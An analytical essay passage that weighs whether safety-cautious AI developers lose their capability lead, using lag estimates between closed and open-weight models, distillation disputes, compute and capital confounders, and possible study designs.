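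If OpenAI was improving at the frontier's usual pace, delays explain at most part of why it fell behind. Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index when it came out, about 7 points above GPT-6 Astra. The longest estimates for the hold on OpenAI's largest run (39 days), the September pause (11 days) and the cancelled release (47 days) add up to 97 days, or 4.0 points at that pace. The actual setback was probably smaller, since some work continued and the delays may have overlapped.

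At Anthropic's recent pace of 29 points a year, however, 97 days of progress would add 7.7 points, enough to explain the whole gap. Outsiders don't know how quickly OpenAI's unreleased models were improving, so they can't rule this out.

Anthropic and Google, the companies that overtook OpenAI, have the highest and third-highest safety scores. Anthropic had paused some of its training that summer and had outside evaluators test Fable 5.2, yet it released the stronger model. If OpenAI did lose the lead because of delays, Anthropic benefited most, and it was also a cautious developer that had slowed down.

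OpenAI held the record in the spring while Anthropic was restricting Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview was already the better model, Anthropic missed up to two months in the lead. Anthropic took the record in June and still held it in mid-July despite the suspension of Fable 5, because no rival had released a higher-scoring model.

No later delay has had an effect as lasting as the withheld chatbots of 2022, after which OpenAI won the consumer market.

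## Whether less cautious developers lead or follow

A delay of a few weeks is short compared with the gap between the leading developers and most developers with low safety grades. DeepSeek has come within about three points of the record on Epoch AI's index, and xAI's Grok 4 was roughly level with the best model for about four weeks in the summer of 2025. Epoch AI put Grok 4 about 0.2 points ahead of OpenAI's o3 in its May 2026 edition and slightly behind it in a later one, so it is unclear whether xAI ever held the record. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place in October 2026, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. All four models came from the three companies with the highest safety grades.

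The less cautious developers have therefore mostly been followers. Reproducing a capability soon after another developer has reached it usually costs less than reaching it first.

### Why following costs less

A leader has to pay for ideas that fail. If testing a research idea at full scale costs $100 million and one idea in five works, the leader spends $500 million on average for each success. A follower that knows which idea worked spends $100 million, or less if the leader published the method. Even if the leader publishes nothing, its released model proves that the result is possible.

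Other developers quickly followed OpenAI in releasing reasoning models. DeepSeek's R1 came out 130 days after OpenAI previewed o1, and Anthropic released its reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 35 days after R1. Careful developers follow too, though in this case DeepSeek, the less careful of the two, followed sooner.

Reaching a given level of capability also takes less computing power over time. Epoch AI estimates that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 33 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. DeepSeek's updated R1 came out three months later with almost the same index score and took 4 × 10²⁴, about an eighth as many. That reduction need not come from copying, because leaders can also repeat old results with less computing power. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b came within 1.5 points of both models in August 2025 with 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations. But a follower never has to do the larger training run that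 first reached that level.

Researchers take knowledge with them when they change employers, as Mistral's founders did when they left Meta and Google. Such moves probably help Chinese developers less than people assume. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, according to research Qian cites. She says leading Chinese developers pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do.

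### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The student's developer sends the teacher many prompts, discards the bad answers and trains the student to give answers like the rest. The student learns more from each example if the developer can also see the teacher's probabilities, but customers of a commercial service usually see only the text. A teacher might give the next word a 70 percent chance of being "cold" and a 25 percent chance of being "wet", which is more informative than the word "cold" alone.

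Developers often distil their own models, as DeepSeek did when it trained six smaller models on R1's outputs. The dispute is about distilling a rival's model without permission. Distillation saves the follower from writing examples or finding good answers by trial and error, but the follower still needs chips and a capable model to start from.

Good examples matter most in the training that comes after a model has learned to predict text, and developers now put much more computing power into that stage. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that this later training used about 5 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 and would use 55 percent by late 2026.

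The American government has accused Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, of extracting data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA made the claim in a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, described the claim as "asserted, and unshown". Mozilla campaigns for open models, so it is not neutral either.

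The dates limit how much Fable 5 could have contributed to K3. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and switched it off for everyone on 12 June, after the US government barred foreigners from using it. If access returned when the ban on Mythos ended on 30 June, the model was available for about 19 days before Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero and R1 in less than twelve days, so 19 days is long enough to influence a late round of training, but too short to explain most of K3's ability. Moonshot could have used older Claude models for longer.

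Distillation accusations against other developers are also hard to check. Zvi, in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, assumes that Z.ai distilled its model from Claude. DeepSeek says that the OpenAI answers in its training data got there by accident. China has also defended distillation itself, arguing that banning it is an unfair trade practice, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Outputs from American models have probably helped some Chinese models, but public evidence doesn't show how much.

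### How far behind the followers are

Most estimates of the lag compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is only a rough substitute for comparing less cautious developers with more cautious ones. The estimates also differ in method.

For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available and finds the last date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. To allow for error, it randomly resamples the benchmark results many times and recalculates the scores. It counts the open model as having caught up if that model scores higher in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. Epoch AI published an earlier estimate in October 2025.

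Two other estimates cover only hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports the institute's own tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index. People sometimes mistakenly quote his result for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as a general lag.

Mozilla used METR's measurements of the longest tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days since a closed model first reached the open model's score. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* explains that Raschka used the first version of Artificial Analysis' Progress Index throughout so revisions would not distort the comparison.

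| Estimate | Date | Scope | Method | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open-weight models | Capability index, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open-weight models | Capability index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Håvard Tveit Ihle, in Hindustan Times | June 2026 | Chinese models | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Håvard Tveit Ihle, in Hindustan Times | June 2026 | Chinese models | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
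| AISI | July 2026 | Open-weight models, hacking only | Separate tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Open-weight models | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking only | Cybersecurity index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Progress Index | 93 days |

CAISI's eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro is near the top of this range.

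### Why the estimates differ

The choice of tests affects the measured lag most, and the lag almost doubles on private benchmarks. A possible explanation comes from Tveit Ihle, a researcher at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, who told Hindustan Times that Chinese developers seem to "teach to the test", possibly without meaning to.

The measured lag also depends on the rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. Under Epoch AI's rule, an open model can count as level with a closed one that is probably better. When Epoch AI required the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grew from four months to six. The average gap of 8 points supports the six-month figure, because the frontier rises 15 points a year and so takes 6.4 months to gain 8 points.

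The gap is also wider on long tasks than on short ones. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on a set of 70 separate hacking problems from AISI. AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into, or about 20 hours for a human expert. GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5 on that test, a model released seven months before it. AISI gives the second result less weight because it had few such networks, and it can't tell whether the open models lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

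The lag also depends on the date of measurement. By Raschka's measure, K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 days when Moonshot published the model's weights to 93 days on 3 December.

The evidence doesn't show a steady trend in the lag. Epoch AI's estimate rose from three months to four, while AISI's fell from between six and ten months during most of 2025 to between four and seven. On Raschka's index, R1 was 130 days behind at release, K3 was 95 and K3.1 Pro was 64, but Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had been only 71 days behind in July 2024. Mozilla's explanation that "the gap resets every release cycle" fits these figures better than a steadily narrowing or widening gap. A typical lag of about half a year seems reasonable, since the shortest estimates rely mostly on public tests or lenient rules.

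### Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached the top of Arena's coding leaderboard within hours of its release. NDTV reported that it was the first Chinese model to do so.

K3 trailed on broader tests. It was about four months behind Claude Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index. On the Artificial Analysis index, its gap to the leader grew from 3 points in July to 9 in September. About half of that increase came from Anthropic's newer Fable 5.1, and the rest came from changes to the index.

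K3 is weak evidence about caution, whichever ranking one uses. The Future of Life Institute did not grade Moonshot, and the public debate about K3 focused on its price, its ability and the distillation claim, with little discussion of safety tests. Moonshot did make at least one sacrifice for caution with its next model, K3.1 Pro, by leaving cybersecurity material out of the open-weight version's training. Counting K3 as a win for a careless developer would require assuming that a Chinese open-weight company must be careless.

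K3.1 Pro narrowed the gap, but it widened again when Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November. At the start of December, Fable 5.2 had 368 points on the Progress Index and K3.1 Pro had 337.

### Export controls and the crackdown on distillation

If followers depend heavily on leaders, they should fall further behind when they lose access to American chips and model outputs. A test of this began in autumn 2026. Ahmed reported on 27 November that export controls and a crackdown on distillation had put Chinese developers under heavy pressure, and that their models might fall up to nine months behind.

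It is too early to tell whether the restrictions are lengthening the lag. Moonshot had probably done most of its work on K3.1 Pro before the pressure increased, so the models of 2027 will be more informative. Even then, a longer lag wouldn't show whether chips or distillation mattered more, because the restrictions overlap. American developers may also be speeding up for their own reasons, which would lengthen the lag too.

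Some Chinese developers already train models without American chips. According to Gul, Meituan trained its popular first model, LongCat 2.0, entirely on Chinese chips. The model's popularity shows that such a model can be useful and cheap, but it doesn't show that LongCat 2.0 was near the frontier.

Caution may also make a leading developer harder to follow. Anthropic allows only vetted organisations to use Mythos, which limits copying as well as misuse, because rivals can't collect the model's answers to train their own. This would offset part of the disadvantage of being cautious.

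### What followers gain

Less cautious developers have their clearest advantage in price. GLM-5.2 costs less than a tenth as much to run as Fable 5, according to Hindustan Times. Mozilla put K3 two points behind Fable 5 at 30 percent of the price. Skipping safety work explains little of the difference, because the computing power for that work would have cost a developer like DeepSeek well under a million dollars. Followers save much more on research, and competition pushes prices down because anyone with enough hardware can offer an open-weight model.

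Low prices attract a lot of use. In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter were open-weight, and Chinese companies had built seven of them. About 70 percent of the modified models on Hugging Face are now based on Chinese models, according to Trivium. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that hardly anyone used R1 for valuable work, but that K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its sales.

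Followers have found it harder to turn that use into income. Closed developers took 96 percent of the revenue from models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, though open models have improved since. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue was about $300 million in June 2026, 0.6 percent of Anthropic's run rate in late May. Less than two days after releasing K3, the company stopped accepting new subscriptions because it was running out of computing capacity.

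Open weights don't remove that problem for customers. K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up uses at least 64 specialised chips. Many companies that want to run an open model themselves would have to choose a smaller one, further behind the frontier than the estimates above suggest.

The evidence therefore partly supports the market version of the claim. Developers with low safety grades, such as Z.ai and DeepSeek, can win many users without leading in capability. But these users seem to come mainly for low prices and control over the model, and the developers have earned little from them so far.

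### How far a leader can slow down

A close follower can still affect what a leader is willing to do. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that American developers can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead".

The limit depends on how far the follower relies on the leader. Suppose both normally advance at the same pace, and the leader is L months ahead. If the leader slows to a fraction g of that pace and the follower continues at a fraction f, the follower catches up after

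L / (f − g) months, as long as f is greater than g.

If a developer with a six-month lead stops completely and the follower continues at full speed, the follower catches up in six months. If the leader instead slows to three quarters of its normal pace, it keeps the lead for two years. But a follower that relies on the leader's methods and outputs would slow down too. If the follower's pace fell by half, the leader could stop for a year before being caught, or continue at three quarters speed and never be caught.

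Catching up is also easier than pulling ahead, because a developer that has caught up has nobody left to copy. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, said a Chinese company had less than a 20 percent chance of surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, was more optimistic and thought China could realistically catch up in three to five years.

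Qian, who studies Chinese AI at GovAI, replied to Amodei in December. She had asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, and none had a clear answer. She argues that in practice they want the largest lead possible, so "get ahead first" can become a permanent reason not to regulate the pace of development.

Qian attributes this partly to a belief that China has hidden advantages. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and electricity can't replace missing chips. The Chinese government's access to personal data helps less than it seems, because Chinese and American developers train largely on the same, mostly Western, web pages. She concludes that these advantages would not let China take a consequential lead during a slowdown.

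Her reply doesn't refute Amodei's basic point that a long enough pause would use up any lead if the follower kept advancing. She disputes how close China is to overtaking and whether a larger lead would ever satisfy those who ask for one. The lag estimates support her on both questions. OpenAI's two training pauses in 2026 lasted 25 days in total, while the shortest lag estimate in the table is 93 days.

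Amodei's concern is stronger where a follower can do harm without overtaking anyone. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks that SaferAI gave it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that its successor, GLM-5.3, used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each.

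In November, the evaluation company Vals tested how well models could break into two simulated corporate networks. An OpenAI model available only to approved users completed about 81 percent of the objectives and a downloadable DeepSeek model completed 73 percent, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. Withholding a dangerous model gives defenders perhaps only a few months to prepare before a downloadable model can do much of the same work.

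For a single company deciding whether to slow down, the nearest American rival matters more than China. In July 2026 OpenAI was about 19 days behind Anthropic, while Moonshot, the closest Chinese developer, was 127 days behind.

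## What else could explain who leads

The companies with the best safety grades also tend to have more chips, money and staff than their rivals. Any of these could raise both a company's safety grade and its models' scores. A factor that affects both is called a confounder, and it can make caution look helpful or harmful when it has no effect, or hide a real effect.

### An invented example

Suppose six firms differ only in their computing power and their caution. Each unit of computing power adds 10 points to a firm's best model, and each unit of caution takes away 2:

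capability = 100 + 10 × computing power − 2 × caution.

Firms with more computing power also choose more caution, because they can afford it.

| Firm | Computing power | Caution | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 108 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 106 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 114 |
| D | 2 | 4 | 112 |
| E | 3 | 5 | 120 |
| F | 3 | 6 | 118 |

In each pair of firms with equal computing power, the more cautious firm scores 2 points lower. This is true of B compared with A, D with C, and F with E. Across all six firms, however, caution looks helpful. The two most cautious firms have the two best models, and the best-fitting straight line rises by 2.6 points for each unit of caution.

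The size of the error depends on how much computing power rises with caution. In this data, each extra unit of caution comes with 0.46 more units of computing power on average, and each unit of computing power adds 10 points. The apparent effect of caution is therefore −2 + 10 × 0.46 = 2.6 points. If the cautious firms had less computing power than the others, the apparent effect would be more negative than −2.

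### Computing power

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American developers used for research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed. The table shows them alongside the safety and capability scores from July 2026.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range | Safety score | ECI |
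|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 2.28 | 161.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 2.01 | 154.6 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 2.66 | 162.5 |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 1.32 | 154.3 |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 0.65 | 153.9 |

The two developers with the least computing power also have the two lowest safety scores and the two weakest models. Computing power therefore probably makes caution look more helpful than it is. But it doesn't explain why Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI, which used about 46 percent more computing power. The ranges for computing power are wide because developers rarely disclose their chips, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) acknowledges some guesswork.

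A rough calculation can show how much computing power matters to the correlation of 0.93 between safety and capability among the nine graded companies. Epoch AI has no such estimates for Alibaba, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral, so suppose that each uses less than xAI, in the order just given. The ranking by computing power then has a correlation of 0.950 with capability and 0.883 with safety. The usual formula for a partial correlation, which removes the part that computing power can account for, gives

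(0.933 − 0.950 × 0.883) / √((1 − 0.950²)(1 − 0.883²)) = 0.64.

With nine companies, a partial correlation must reach about 0.71 to be statistically significant. Reordering the last four companies gives partial correlations from 0.60 to 0.89. Computing power could therefore explain much of the link between safety and capability, but the link stays positive after controlling for it, and the capability version of the claim requires a negative link.

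Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that computing power is the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. A developer with a tenth of the computing power can try to catch up through better methods, copying or distillation. But developers use most of their computing power for experiments, so the one with more can also test more ideas, and it can copy its rival's published methods. The essay's rough guess is that distillation makes computing power go several times further, which would not be enough to close a tenfold gap. It acknowledges that its evidence is limited.

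### Export controls

American export controls restrict China's access to advanced chips, and Chinese replacements are scarce. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the whole country's AI computing power at 2.7 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, using one calculation from chip supplies and another from demand. That is about 1.6 times what OpenAI alone used at the end of 2025.

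Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. If the chip shortage caused some of that lag, attributing all of it to a lack of caution would overstate how much caution helps.

But export controls didn't create the link between safety and capability. Without the three Chinese companies, the other six, which face no export controls, are in the same order on both lists in July. In August, after xAI had passed Meta, their correlation is still 0.94, above the roughly 0.89 needed for significance with six companies. Mistral is far poorer than the other five, though.

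### Capital

American developers also have much more money behind them than Chinese ones. The Next Web (2026) reports that private investment in AI in 2025 came to $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, or 23 to 1. The ratio is much smaller for capital spending by large technology companies, which can pay for chips out of their own profits. Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* cites 2025 estimates of $425 billion for the American companies and $57 billion for the Chinese ones, or about 7.5 to 1.

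Capital biases the comparison in the same direction as computing power, but the two biases overlap because capital pays for computing power. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure, almost 60 percent of its revenue that quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Correcting separately for capital would count much of the same advantage twice.

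Capital also depends on earlier success. If caution helped Anthropic win business customers, and their payments bought chips, then comparing Anthropic only with companies that have as much money would leave out that benefit. It would also hide some of the loss if caution had driven customers away. A fair test would match companies on the money and chips they had before their caution could have affected either.

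### Staff and experience

Qian reports that DeepSeek had one twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025. If Anthropic gave 5 percent of its staff to safety, that group would be as large as all of DeepSeek. A system card that took ten people a month to write would use 20 times as large a share of DeepSeek's workforce as of Anthropic's. A bigger staff makes it easier both to build strong models and to document their safety, so staff size also makes caution seem to help developers lead.

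Pay affects which researchers a company can attract. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs*, early-career researchers earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for lower prices in China. This gap is much smaller than the roughly eightfold difference Qian gives for leading developers in the two countries.

American developers also ask for more experience. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) found that technical jobs at American developers required 5.5 years on average, compared with 1.6 at six Chinese companies. Part of the gap comes from counting jobs with no stated requirement as zero. Among jobs that state a figure, the averages are 5.5 and 3.4 years.

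These figures describe what companies want from new staff, not how experienced their current staff are. Hiring customs also differ. Chinese companies recruit heavily from universities, and DeepSeek's chief executive says it hires "on ability, not experience". If experience helps people build and test models, it makes the more cautious American developers look better than their caution alone would. Experience is less useful for explaining differences within the United States.

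### Disclosure laws

Disclosure laws can make leaders look more cautious because some apply only to large developers. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), it requires a published plan for catastrophic risks only from developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. Most open-weight models fall below the computing threshold.

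The European Union has required documentation from providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) explains that free open-source models without "systemic risk" are partly exempt. Their developers need only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Chinese rules probably raise safety grades less than the EU's, since companies don't have to publish the assessments they submit.

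The Future of Life Institute's scoring shows roughly how large any bias could be. Safety frameworks and information sharing each make up a sixth of a company's score, so if legal duties raised its grades in both by one full letter, its overall score would rise by 0.33 points. Subtracting 0.33 points from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta would still leave all four ahead of Z.ai, the next company down. The same adjustment could change the order among the lower five, whose scores span only 0.55 points.

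Companies also choose how much to disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness about data, models and their use. IBM, which is far behind the frontier, scored 95, while xAI scored 14. Companies that had signed the EU's code of practice scored only slightly higher than those that had not. The index covers many things besides safety, but it shows that being at the frontier doesn't by itself make a company open.

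### Leadership as a cause of caution

Caution and leadership could also go together because leading gives a company more resources for safety. If Anthropic, like OpenAI, used about half of its computing power for research and development at the end of 2025, the 6 percent share for safety that it later reported would come to about 36,000 H100-equivalents. Mistral trained its largest model on 3,800 chips, which would be fewer than 12,000 H100-equivalents even if each were three times as fast as an H100. Anthropic's safety work could therefore use more computing power than Mistral used to train that model, while taking up a small part of Anthropic's computing power for research.

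Leaders also reach dangerous capabilities first, as Anthropic did with Mythos, so they more often have reason to restrict a model. A company with weaker models would have fewer cautious acts on its record even if it were just as careful.

Public scrutiny has a less certain effect on a leading company's safety score. Journalists, regulators and customers ask the company for more documents, which raises its score if it supplies them, but they also find more of its failures, which lowers the score.

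Money and dangerous capabilities both make caution look helpful even if it slows a company down. Using earlier safety grades, as suggested above, would reduce but not remove this bias.

### Selection and better products

Indices of AI companies tend to leave out those that have failed or lost importance. Wan and colleagues report that only six of the ten companies in the first edition of their index, from 2023, appear in all three editions. The other four are Cohere, Hugging Face, Inflection and Stability AI. A company that is left out hasn't necessarily failed, but caution will look more helpful than it was if careful companies fail and disappear from the data, and less helpful if careless ones do.

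Safety work may also improve products, for example by making a model follow instructions more reliably. Researchers shouldn't adjust for this effect, because it would be a real benefit of caution. The evidence for it is limited. Wang and colleagues found that models with better results on knowledge tests completed more simulated customer-service tasks (correlation +0.60), but after adjusting for those results, none of three safety scores had a significant link with success. The strongest remaining correlation was 0.23 in size. With about 20 models, their test could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or larger, so it could have missed a useful benefit.

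### Comparing a company with its earlier self

No published study seems to have measured whether caution makes an AI developer lose its lead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that delaying a release for more testing "risks losing market share to less-cautious competitors", but that is not an estimate of the loss. The race models by Gan and other researchers that appear at the start are theoretical. Better evidence would have to come from situations where a developer's caution changed but little else did.

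Researchers could follow the same company over time, which removes the effect of fixed differences between companies, such as country and founders. They would need the date of each change in the company's safety practice, the score of every model it released and its computing power in each period. The rough check of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revised policies described above used this approach, but without data on computing power.

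In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of safety frameworks from 12 developers and traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. He did not compare the revisions with model capability, but a researcher could use his data to study whether models improved faster after a company weakened its commitments.

The dates would be a problem because written rules may change long before or after practice does. By Zhu's strict standard, companies also failed to identify 64 percent of material changes in their own accounts of the revisions. Zhu used an AI system from Anthropic's Claude family for the first round of coding, and no other person coded the changes independently.

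Between 2024 and 2025, Mistral's transparency score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29, OpenAI's by 14, Google's by 6, Anthropic's by 5 and Amazon's by 2. Mistral and Meta, whose scores fell most, were also falling behind in capability. But Wan and colleagues changed many of the indicators used for the scores between the two editions, so not all of the decline reflects changes in behaviour.

Any such comparison assumes that nothing else changed the company's pace at the same time. This assumption fails at Anthropic, because its spending on computing power has been growing about fourfold a year and it has been using AI more in its own research. The effect of looser rules may also be too small to detect. If they made a developer improve 10 percent faster than the usual 15 points a year, it would gain an extra 1.5 points a year, which is less than the margin of error of a single score.

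Comparing a developer with its rivals would help only if the rivals didn't react to what it did. In the race experiment described earlier, Fernández Domingos and Han found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. The odds were about 1.9 times as high in their fullest model without the opening move. If AI companies behave similarly, one developer's looser rules would also change the behavior of the rivals researchers compare it with.

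### Before and after a disclosure law

A new law changes companies' obligations on a known date, which makes it easier to study than a company's own decision. Researchers could compare developers the law covers with those it doesn't, before and after it takes effect. Suppose the covered developers go from gaining 14 points a year to 13, while the others go from 12 to 13. The law's estimated effect is a loss of 2 points a year, because the covered developers slowed by 1 while the others sped up by 1.

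The calculation assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the law. That is unlikely, because California's thresholds separate the richest developers from everyone else. Too few developers have revenue close to $500 million for researchers to compare those just above that line with those just below it. Companies also prepare early, as xAI did when it dated its framework the day before California's law took effect.

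The EU's rules took effect in stages, which could help show whether regulation slows developers. Providers of general-purpose models have had documentation duties since August 2025, but the EU could not fine them for breaches until a year later. If companies ignored the duties until they faced fines, any slowdown should appear after the second date. New York's law could provide another test.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues have come closest to studying the European law's effects, though they did not look at capability or release dates. They searched more than 4 million project descriptions, a million discussions and 73 million notes on changes on Hugging Face, up to September 2026, and found only about 1,500 records that mentioned the law. Most statements about compliance concerned who was responsible for it, with little about how to achieve it. This doesn't prove that the law had little effect,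 because a company can comply without mentioning it.

Even a good study of a disclosure law could greatly understate how much a developer loses by being cautious alone. Publishing test results takes less time than running the tests, and a law that binds all the leading developers need not put any of them behind the others. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, co-author of one of the race models described earlier, says in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that firms may favour regulation because common limits reduce the pressure to give up safety.

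The voluntary White House accord of 2026 commits its signatories to four layers of safety controls and audits. Gan predicts that it will not slow the race because each company can still decide what share of its computing power to use for capability research. Researchers could test that prediction if companies disclosed this share before and after signing.

### Delays imposed from outside

A delay that a developer didn't choose can show how much the developer loses by waiting to release a model. Researchers would need the dates when the model was ready and when customers received it, and weekly sales and use for the developer and its rivals. They would also have to assume that the delay was unrelated to how well the developer was doing. That assumption doesn't hold for the American government's intervention over Anthropic's models in June 2026, because the government acted partly in response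 to what those models could do.

Staggered access may be more useful. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) studies how Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected companies early access to Mythos Preview, affected outside researchers who look for security flaws and had no access. Some worked on code whose owners got Mythos in April, others on code from IBM, which got it in May, and others on code whose owners got it when the project expanded in June. Those who worked on Chinese code never faced a competitor with the model. The different dates allow a comparison between researchers who faced the new competition early, late or never.

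The same dates could help estimate what withholding Mythos cost Anthropic. If companies that received it in April went on to spend more with Anthropic than similar companies that had to wait, the difference would suggest how much revenue Anthropic lost by delaying. Anthropic has the sales records for this, but no such analysis is public. The comparison could also be skewed because Anthropic chose the first companies, and large technology firms might have increased their spending anyway.

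A developer that planned to release a model gradually could solve that problem by choosing at random which business customers received access first, then comparing their spending with that of customers who waited six weeks. This would measure sales lost to the delay well, but it would not show whether a rival took the lead in capability, because every customer would face the same rivals.

### Matched pairs

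The last approach is to compare two developers with similar resources and different levels of caution. xAI and Anthropic are both American and have safety grades of F and C+, but their resources differ too. Anthropic used nearly twice as much computing power at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's ranges for the two don't overlap. If Anthropic's computing power grows as fast as its spending on computing power, it takes almost six months to double. xAI was about seven months behind Anthropic in July 2026, so computing power alone might account for most of the gap.

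xAI's lower use was partly a choice, because its owner rented chips to other companies in 2026, including Anthropic. This makes the pair harder to use, since chips that xAI might have used for its own models were helping the company it was supposed to be compared with.

Anthropic and Meta are a closer match on computing power. Anthropic used about 19 percent more, well within the uncertainty, and its safety score was twice as high as Meta's. Its best model was 8.2 points ahead of Meta's in July. That fits the view that caution does no great harm, but Meta was still recovering from the failure of Llama 4.

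The method assumes that the matched companies don't differ in other ways that matter, such as management, data or research talent. The comparison between OpenAI and Google DeepMind shows that this assumption is unreliable. OpenAI used about 10 percent more computing power than Google DeepMind, and the two companies' safety scores were only 0.27 points apart, yet OpenAI's best model was 7.1 points ahead.
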